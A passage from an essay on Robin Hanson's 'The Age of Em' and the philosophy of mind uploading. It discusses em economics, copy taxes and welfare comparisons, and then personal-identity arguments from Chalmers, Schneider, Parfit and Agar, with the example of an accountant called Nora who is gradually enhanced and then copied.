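Hanson expects biological people to retire together and live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. They would own everything at first, and their wealth would grow quickly even as their share of the total shrank. Suppose the economy doubles every month, but the retirees spend half of what their investments earn, so their wealth doubles every two months. After a year they are 64 times as rich but own less than 2% of the economy.

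Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a bleaker possibility, in which most people scrape by on tiny savings or state subsidies and cannot afford the period's best technology. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to the book, describes this as unlikely if people own some capital, keep most of it and do not have too many children. The first condition is already demanding, since many American families own no shares.

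Humans may find it harder to keep their property. Hanson points out that we do not kill retired people and take their property, partly because that would endanger institutions everyone relies on and partly because we have ties to retirees. He would therefore integrate ems into human society rather than segregate them. Caplan objects that ems would have far more time to change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year.

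That figure requires about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation took 25 years, there would be 40 a year. The risk would then be 18% in one year and 33% over two, which is still alarming. But the assumption that the risk is the same in every generation is a guess. Respect for property might become a habit, or it might weaken as ems forgot their human origins. Hanson replied that he was offering a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. Caplan himself does not expect a revolt, because he thinks people would copy only the most docile workers.

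### AI has come first

*The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. By November 2026, the best AI agent was completing 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, while the most advanced brain emulation was of a fly and had no memory. AI will therefore almost certainly be able to do most jobs well before anyone can emulate a person.

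If AI can do a lawyer's work with $200 of computing, an em who needs $2,000 of hardware to do the same work cannot cover her costs, so nobody will copy her for profit. Some people might still upload themselves hoping to live longer, but they would need capital to pay for it. Hanson's basic argument about wages still holds because companies can copy AI too, but his predictions about clans, marriage and religion do not. Caplan thought those predictions would tell us little anyway, and *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* argues that ems would differ only modestly from other AI because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate.

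Ems could still compete for work that customers want a person to do. A patient who refuses an AI therapist might accept an emulated one who remembers a human childhood and has been through a divorce. Copying could then lower wages in jobs that AI had spared. Wages would fall less if patients regarded ems as machines, or if they valued a therapist's attention partly because she could not give it to everyone.

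### Taxing copies or holding them back

Hanson would rather tax copying than ban it. Suppose employers want one million contract lawyers at $100,000 a year each, and want twice as many whenever the wage halves. At a wage of $2,000, they would use 50 million ems. A yearly tax of $3,000 on each em would raise what employers pay to $5,000 and reduce the number of ems to 20 million. It would bring in $60 billion a year, enough to pay each of the million displaced lawyers $60,000. Hanson notes that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

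Ems and their employers could move to a country without the tax, and Hanson thinks a worldwide limit would require strong surveillance. Enforcement may be less difficult than he suggests, because 20 million ems would need large data centres, which are hard to hide, though a few thousand would be much easier to conceal. He also warns that delay could make the transition more abrupt, because hardware would keep getting cheaper during a ban. When the ban ended, copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

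A clan might also limit its own numbers to keep its pay up. If a 1% rise in its price costs a seller ε% of its sales, with ε above 1, its most profitable price is

price = cost × ε / (ε − 1)

With ε at 2, a clan whose hardware costs $2,000 a year would charge $4,000. If rival clans were nearly as good and ε were 20, it would charge about $2,100. Hanson expects some clans to control copying centrally, which would let them charge more than the cost of a copy, as software companies do to recover what they spent on development. His prediction of very low wages therefore depends on competition between clans, and a company that owned most of the scans could prevent that competition. Biological lawyers could not compete at either price, because they cannot live on $4,000 a year.

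### What competition could select against

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living. Minds that only work and copy themselves could crowd out those that also spend time on play, art or conversation. If an em has to work 12 hours a day to pay for the hardware she runs on, one who works 11 hours earns 8% less and cannot pay for hers.

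Consciousness might also disappear. Bostrom imagined uploads replacing parts of their minds with standard modules that did particular tasks better. If the most efficient modules were not conscious, the result could be a highly advanced civilisation in which nobody experienced anything. He thought preventing this would probably require a singleton, a single authority able to control evolution across the whole world.

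Hanson accepts part of this. He wrote in 1994 that selection would eliminate "frills" that contributed too little to long-run productivity. But rest and friendship may well contribute enough, since exhausted or lonely people often work badly. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would inherit mostly the same desires as humans, even those that no longer served a purpose. He also thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign them much, so he expects ems to have less interest in art, sex and parenting but not to lose such capacities completely. When a reader of Caplan's critique suggested removing ems' self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working.

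This reply holds only until somebody understands the brain well enough to redesign it. Hanson thinks the em era may end around then and makes no firm predictions about what follows, so he and Bostrom are mostly describing different periods. The worry about consciousness is more pressing when AI arrives before ems, because the minds that do the work may never have had human desires or experiences to lose.

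### Whether poor and busy lives are worth living

Ems would be poor in that their pay would barely cover their upkeep. Hanson argues that they would not have to suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and that they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He adds that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan answers that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that people in poverty do not share the romantic view that life on very little is fine. But most of them also face hunger or illness, so their views are weaker evidence about life as a healthy em with a comfortable virtual home.

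Hanson's picture also requires that nobody mistreats the ems. Caplan argues that employers could use pain and the threat of death against workers who couldn't quit, and cites the Soviet nuclear scientists who worked quickly and well in fear of Stalin. Hanson replies that slaves have rarely been very productive, that fear is a poor way to get creative work, and that enslaving someone whose wage barely covers her upkeep brings little profit. But thieves could torture a stolen copy without leaving physical evidence, a danger Hanson himself raised in 1994.

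An em's willingness to be copied is weaker evidence of a good life than it seems, because the original consents to work that the copy will do. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that egoists who did not identify with their copies might agree to almost anything on the copies' behalf. Investors would also look for people who valued life even when it was hard. Copies of these people might sincerely enjoy lives that most of us would hate, but we could not conclude that an average person would enjoy them.

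Suppose, though, that em lives are slightly good, on a welfare scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. In one world, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 50. In another, those same people are retired, each with a welfare of 80, and share the world with 10 trillion ems.

| | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No ems | 500 billion | 50 |
| Ems at 2 | 20.8 trillion | 2.1 |
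| Ems at −1 | −9.2 trillion | −0.9 |

If each copied mind, or em, has a welfare level of 2, total welfare rises about 42-fold while average welfare falls by 96%, even though every biological person is better off. Someone who wants the largest total should therefore welcome this world, while someone who wants the highest average should oppose it. Hanson says it does well by the number of creatures who find their lives worth living.

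Each view has a well-known problem. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that maximising total welfare means preferring a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with wonderful lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. If the goal is to maximise average welfare, adding happy people counts as making the world worse when they are less happy than those already there, even if nobody loses anything.

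The total also depends heavily on how an em's day feels. Lowering each em's score from 2 to −1 turns an enormous gain into an enormous loss. If ems are not conscious, they add nothing to the total, and only the 10 billion retirees count.

Some philosophers reject both measures because they think we have reason to make people happier but no reason to create extra people just because they would be happy. On their view, the prospect of trillions of pleasant em lives is no reason to create them, and Hanson's scenario is good mainly if the retirees stay rich and safe. Most of these philosophers would still object to creating trillions of miserable ems, but they find it hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour.

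## Whether an enhanced or copied person is still the same person

Suppose an accountant called Nora can no longer keep up with AI. Each month a clinic replaces 1% of her original brain with silicon circuits, and after 100 months no brain tissue is left. Her employer then copies her, so two people remember Nora's childhood. Both are healthy, well paid and happy. Nora has gained only if at least one of them is Nora, or someone whose happiness she has as much reason to want as her own. Otherwise she paid the clinic to replace her with somebody else, even though statistics on income and life satisfaction would still improve.

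People sometimes say that a friend is a different person since her divorce, meaning that her character or values have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes such changes from the question of whether she still exists. If one twin died, the other's survival would not save her, even if the two were alike in every detail. Nora has reason to care about both staying alive and what kind of person she becomes.

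### What has to continue

Biological accounts tie a person to living tissue. If Nora is her brain, she is gone by month 100 at the latest. If she is the whole organism, she may survive in a body that silicon controls, but she cannot move to a computer. The whole-organism account fits the common belief that an ultrasound shows someone who will later go to school, even though a foetus has no memories to pass on. Brain transplants are a problem for this account. If surgeons moved Nora's brain into another body, the patient would wake up with her memories and plans, yet on this account Nora would be the body left without a brain.

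According to psychological accounts, Nora survives as whoever inherits her memories, beliefs and intentions, provided that her earlier states of mind cause the later ones. The links can be indirect. On these accounts, an old woman who has forgotten the library fine she paid as a student is still the same person as that student if she remembers being a lawyer and the lawyer remembered the fine. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that the hope of moving into a computer relies on this kind of account.

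Many people feel instead that the question of whether Nora wakes up must have a yes-or-no answer that goes beyond all the facts about her brain and memories. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, calls this the intuitive view and thinks it requires something like an indivisible soul.

Philosophers disagree on this question. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey in which 34% of philosophers favoured a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a version of the intuitive view. About 1,000 philosophers answered a question about uploading in 2020, and 54% called it death and 28% survival. Some of the 54% may accept a psychological view but doubt that software could be conscious.

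### Replacing a brain 1% at a time

Chalmers argues that someone in Nora's position would survive. Replacing 1% of her brain surely doesn't end her existence, so the woman after one month is Nora. The same is true of each month that follows. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the woman after 100 months is Nora. Each operation can be divided into smaller steps, so anyone who thinks that one operation killed her will end up claiming that replacing a single neuron killed her. In that case, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us.

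Chalmers uses the same method for consciousness. Each circuit does exactly what the tissue it replaced did, so Nora behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If her experience were fading, she might be seeing in black and white while sincerely insisting that she saw colours. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own mind, and concludes that her consciousness stays intact.

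Both arguments are about circuits that copy the tissue exactly. Nora wants better ones, so for the arguments to apply, she would have to install exact copies first and improve them later. Chalmers thinks she could also survive the improvements if they came one component at a time and her psychology stayed reasonably continuous.

The best reply comes from Weir, who thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced with Lego. Unlike a brick, a silicon circuit does the work of the tissue it replaces. But that difference answers Weir only if doing the same work is enough to keep a person in existence, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Someone who thinks living tissue matters can say that Nora fades out gradually and is half gone by month 50. Chalmers objects that the brain's matter is always being replaced, so by that reasoning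 we are all fading out. A defender of living tissue could answer that the body replaces its matter with more living tissue, whereas the clinic uses silicon.

Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, they will find it faintly ridiculous to think that the process kills anyone. He is probably right about what people would believe, but the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider pointed out that Nora's family would react the same way to a perfect impostor. The satisfaction of whoever emerges from the process could not settle the question either, because a replacement would be just as satisfied.

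Chalmers makes a more ambitious argument by speeding up the process. If Nora survives when it takes years, it is hard to see why she would not survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds, or when a machine scans and destroys her whole brain at once. A critic can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one is arguably still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers considers this his opponents' best reply. He would be happy to upload gradually but would hesitate before an instant, destructive scan.

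### Schneider's doubts

Schneider calls herself a transhumanist, according to Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, but she doubts that people would survive merging with AI or uploading. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book published in Nautilus, she warns that microchips may be unable to support consciousness. Even if they can, someone who buys one enhancement after another might at some point cease to exist without anybody noticing.

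Schneider's case against uploading uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan he is dismayed to find himself still in the scanner, with the tumour, while the android begins the life he had paid for. If having Jake's pattern of memories and thoughts were enough to be Jake, both of them would be Jake, but they are clearly two people. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that requirement, only the man in the scanner is Jake, and nobody can survive by uploading.

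The story of the man in the scanner is a much stronger objection to scanning and copying than to gradual replacement. It does not show that Nora died in the clinic, because she stayed in her own skull and followed a continuous path throughout. Schneider has to rely on her doubts about chips and about too much change to argue against gradual replacement.

She proposes to test the chips by replacing some of a patient's brain tissue with them and asking the patient whether any part of their experience has disappeared. This could expose a faulty chip. But if a chip sends exactly the same signals as the tissue it replaces, the patient will report no loss of experience, whether or not there has been one.

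*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) recommends "metaphysical humility" because so much about personal identity is in dispute. It advises people who suspect that they are their brains to add devices to an intact brain rather than replace tissue. Nautilus quotes Schneider as calling uploading suicide, but nobody can know that if the theories are as uncertain as she says.

Her advice makes sense for a healthy worker. Suppose Nora has 40 good years left, an upload would last for 400, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that it would be her. Uploading now gives her an expected 100 years, but also a 75% chance of dying today. If she waits until the end of her life, she keeps her 40 years and still has the chance of another 400, provided that the technology is available and her brain has not decayed. Only the need to compete for work gives her a reason to hurry.

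### Parfit and the second Nora

After Nora's employer copies her, two people have her memories. They cannot both be Nora, since one may be asleep while the other is awake, and a psychological account of identity gives no reason to choose one over the other. Most defenders of such accounts therefore add that a person survives only if she has a single successor. But this implies that Nora would survive if a machine destroyed her and made one copy, but not if it made two.

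Derek Parfit found it absurd that the second copy could make such a difference. "How can a double success be a failure?" he asked. He concluded that identity is not what matters. On his view, Nora should care that someone in the future has her memories and carries out her plans, and it should not trouble her if that person isn't strictly Nora. Being copied would then be about as good as ordinary survival.

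Parfit also thought this concern should be weaker than people's usual concern for their own future, and should weaken further as the psychological links do. Suppose Nora's concern falls in proportion to those links. An enhancement that makes life twice as good but halves the links then leaves her no better off. One that makes life three times as good but leaves only a fifth of the links is worse for her than doing nothing, even though the resulting person may have a wonderful life.

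Weir thinks this view undermines the usual case for uploading. Transhumanists want to escape death because they care enormously about their own survival, and they expect uploading to work because they think a person is only a pattern. But if Parfit is right, such strong concern for survival makes sense only on the intuitive view, so Weir argues that transhumanists cannot consistently combine that concern with the pattern view.

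Ernest Sosa replies to Parfit with the example of someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for square faces. When she learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces, she should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, Nora could learn that her survival consists in having a single psychological successor and still value her survival as much as before. Weir answers that a discovery can also give us reason to stop valuing something. Someone who prizes amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness should reconsider when she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

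Mark Johnston's reply is stronger. He accepts that Nora could reasonably extend her self-concern to both copies, but denies that a few bizarre cases show that identity never matters. His argument works well for people today, who never divide, but would be weaker in an economy like Hanson's, where people copy themselves every day.

### Enhancement that goes too far

Nicholas Agar is mainly concerned with what people would lose through enhancement even if they survived it. In *Humanity's End*, he argues that the most dramatic ways of enhancing our minds could kill us, and that radically longer lives could lack experiences of great value. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, distinguishes moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities near what is now humanly possible, from radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. He accepts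 some moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement.

Agar grants that radically cleverer people would cure more diseases. But a chess player with the power of the computer Deep Blue in her head would miss what Garry Kasparov gained from developing his talent over many years. Nora may love untangling a client's messy accounts, and she would lose that pleasure if she saw the answer at once. Agar also doubts that memory could connect the parts of a life lasting more than 200 years.

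He compares radical change to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people, who keep their memories but take on the aliens' values. They think their lives have improved enormously, but they can no longer love anyone. If Nora came out of the clinic delighted but indifferent to her husband, her delight would be poor evidence that the change had benefited the old Nora.

The reviewer finds much of this speculative. Smarter people could look for harder problems, and enhancement could strengthen memory too. New values may also be better than the old ones. Romans could have called Christians brainwashed, and segregationists could have said the same of civil rights campaigners.

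Agar's boundary also moves as human abilities improve. If the best human abilities improved by 2% a year, each step would look moderate at the time, but after about 350 years those abilities would be 1,000 times greater. People who changed together at that pace could still understand one another and share their lives. Agar's worry is more serious when one partner improves much faster than the other, which is likely wherever enhancement depends on what people can pay.

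Nora's place in the human community might change too. Agar fears that radically enhanced beings would have higher moral status than ordinary people and could justify sacrificing them, as people now sacrifice animals in medical research. The reviewer replies that beings with better moral judgment might instead decide that we treat animals badly and be more careful in how they treat us.

### Changing oneself to keep a job

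Transhumanists insist that enhancement should be optional, but Turner and Schneider warn that employers might require it. Suppose Nora would want at least $30,000 a year to accept the circuits if her job were safe. Her employer requires them if she wants to keep her $50,000 job, and she has no other offer. She agrees because refusing would cost her more, but she is $30,000 a year worse off than if she had kept the job without them.

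Financial pressure alone doesn't make a choice inauthentic. Nora probably chose accountancy partly for the salary, and people emigrate for work without ceasing to be themselves. Some philosophers, including Marya Schechtman, hold that being a person involves making one's experiences into a single life story. Nora could include the operation in hers as something she did for her family.

A brain implant differs from a career because it can alter the judgment by which a worker later approves of it. If the implant makes her enjoy dull work, her contentment afterwards is weak evidence that she chose it freely. Better evidence would be that she wanted the implant before her employer asked, and that she kept it when she could have removed it without losing anything by it. If everyone in a profession enhances because everyone else does, the whole profession might fail both tests even though each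 member signed a consent form.

Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as counsellors advise patients before some genetic tests. This would help a customer who can safely refuse, but it would do little for someone who will lose her home if she does.

### Who owns the house

Property law is based on the assumption that each person has one history. Suppose Nora has a $400,000 house and a $100,000 mortgage when her employer copies her. Chalmers says it is natural to think that the original keeps her possessions and her friends. The copy would then start with nothing, although she remembers saving for the deposit, and if copies were cheap, her wages might barely cover her upkeep. An equal split seems fairer if both are equally continuous with the old Nora, and would give each of them $150,000 after the debt. But if everyone were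 copied again and split their share each time, ten rounds of copying would leave 1,024 people with about $293 each.

If copies started free of debt, Nora could borrow money, spend it on setting up a copy in comfort and let the original go bankrupt. Lenders would therefore want every copy to be liable for loans Nora took out before the copying. Later loans should bind only the copy who took them out.

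That rule would be hard to justify if all the copies were literally one person. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing that could have many instances, as a book can have many copies. In that case, all the Noras would owe whatever any one of them borrowed.

Backups raise a similar problem. Suppose Nora saves a copy of her mind in January, borrows $50,000 in June and dies in July. If her family starts the backup, it will have no memory of the loan. Making it repay the money seems harsh, but cancelling the debt would allow people to spend borrowed money and then return as an earlier version of themselves.

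If a scan destroys Nora's brain and the law treats the upload as her, she has not legally died, and her children may never inherit her house. If the law treats the upload as someone new, the children get the house and the upload is left without a home. The children would therefore benefit financially from the biological view of identity, and the upload from the psychological view.

A contract signed beforehand could settle ownership, but it could be unfair to the original person. In Sawyer's novel, Jake expects to wake up as the android, so he agrees that it will take his possessions and that the man who remains will lose his legal identity and live out his days on the moon. A fair contract would have to be acceptable to him whichever of the two he turned out to be.

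Public payments would need new rules as well. If each copy received a basic income of $21,000 a year and cost $2,000 to run, people could keep $19,000 a year from each copy they made of themselves. If all the copies of one person shared a single payment instead, ten copies would get $2,100 each, just enough to live on, but eleven would get only about $1,900 each, less than their running costs.
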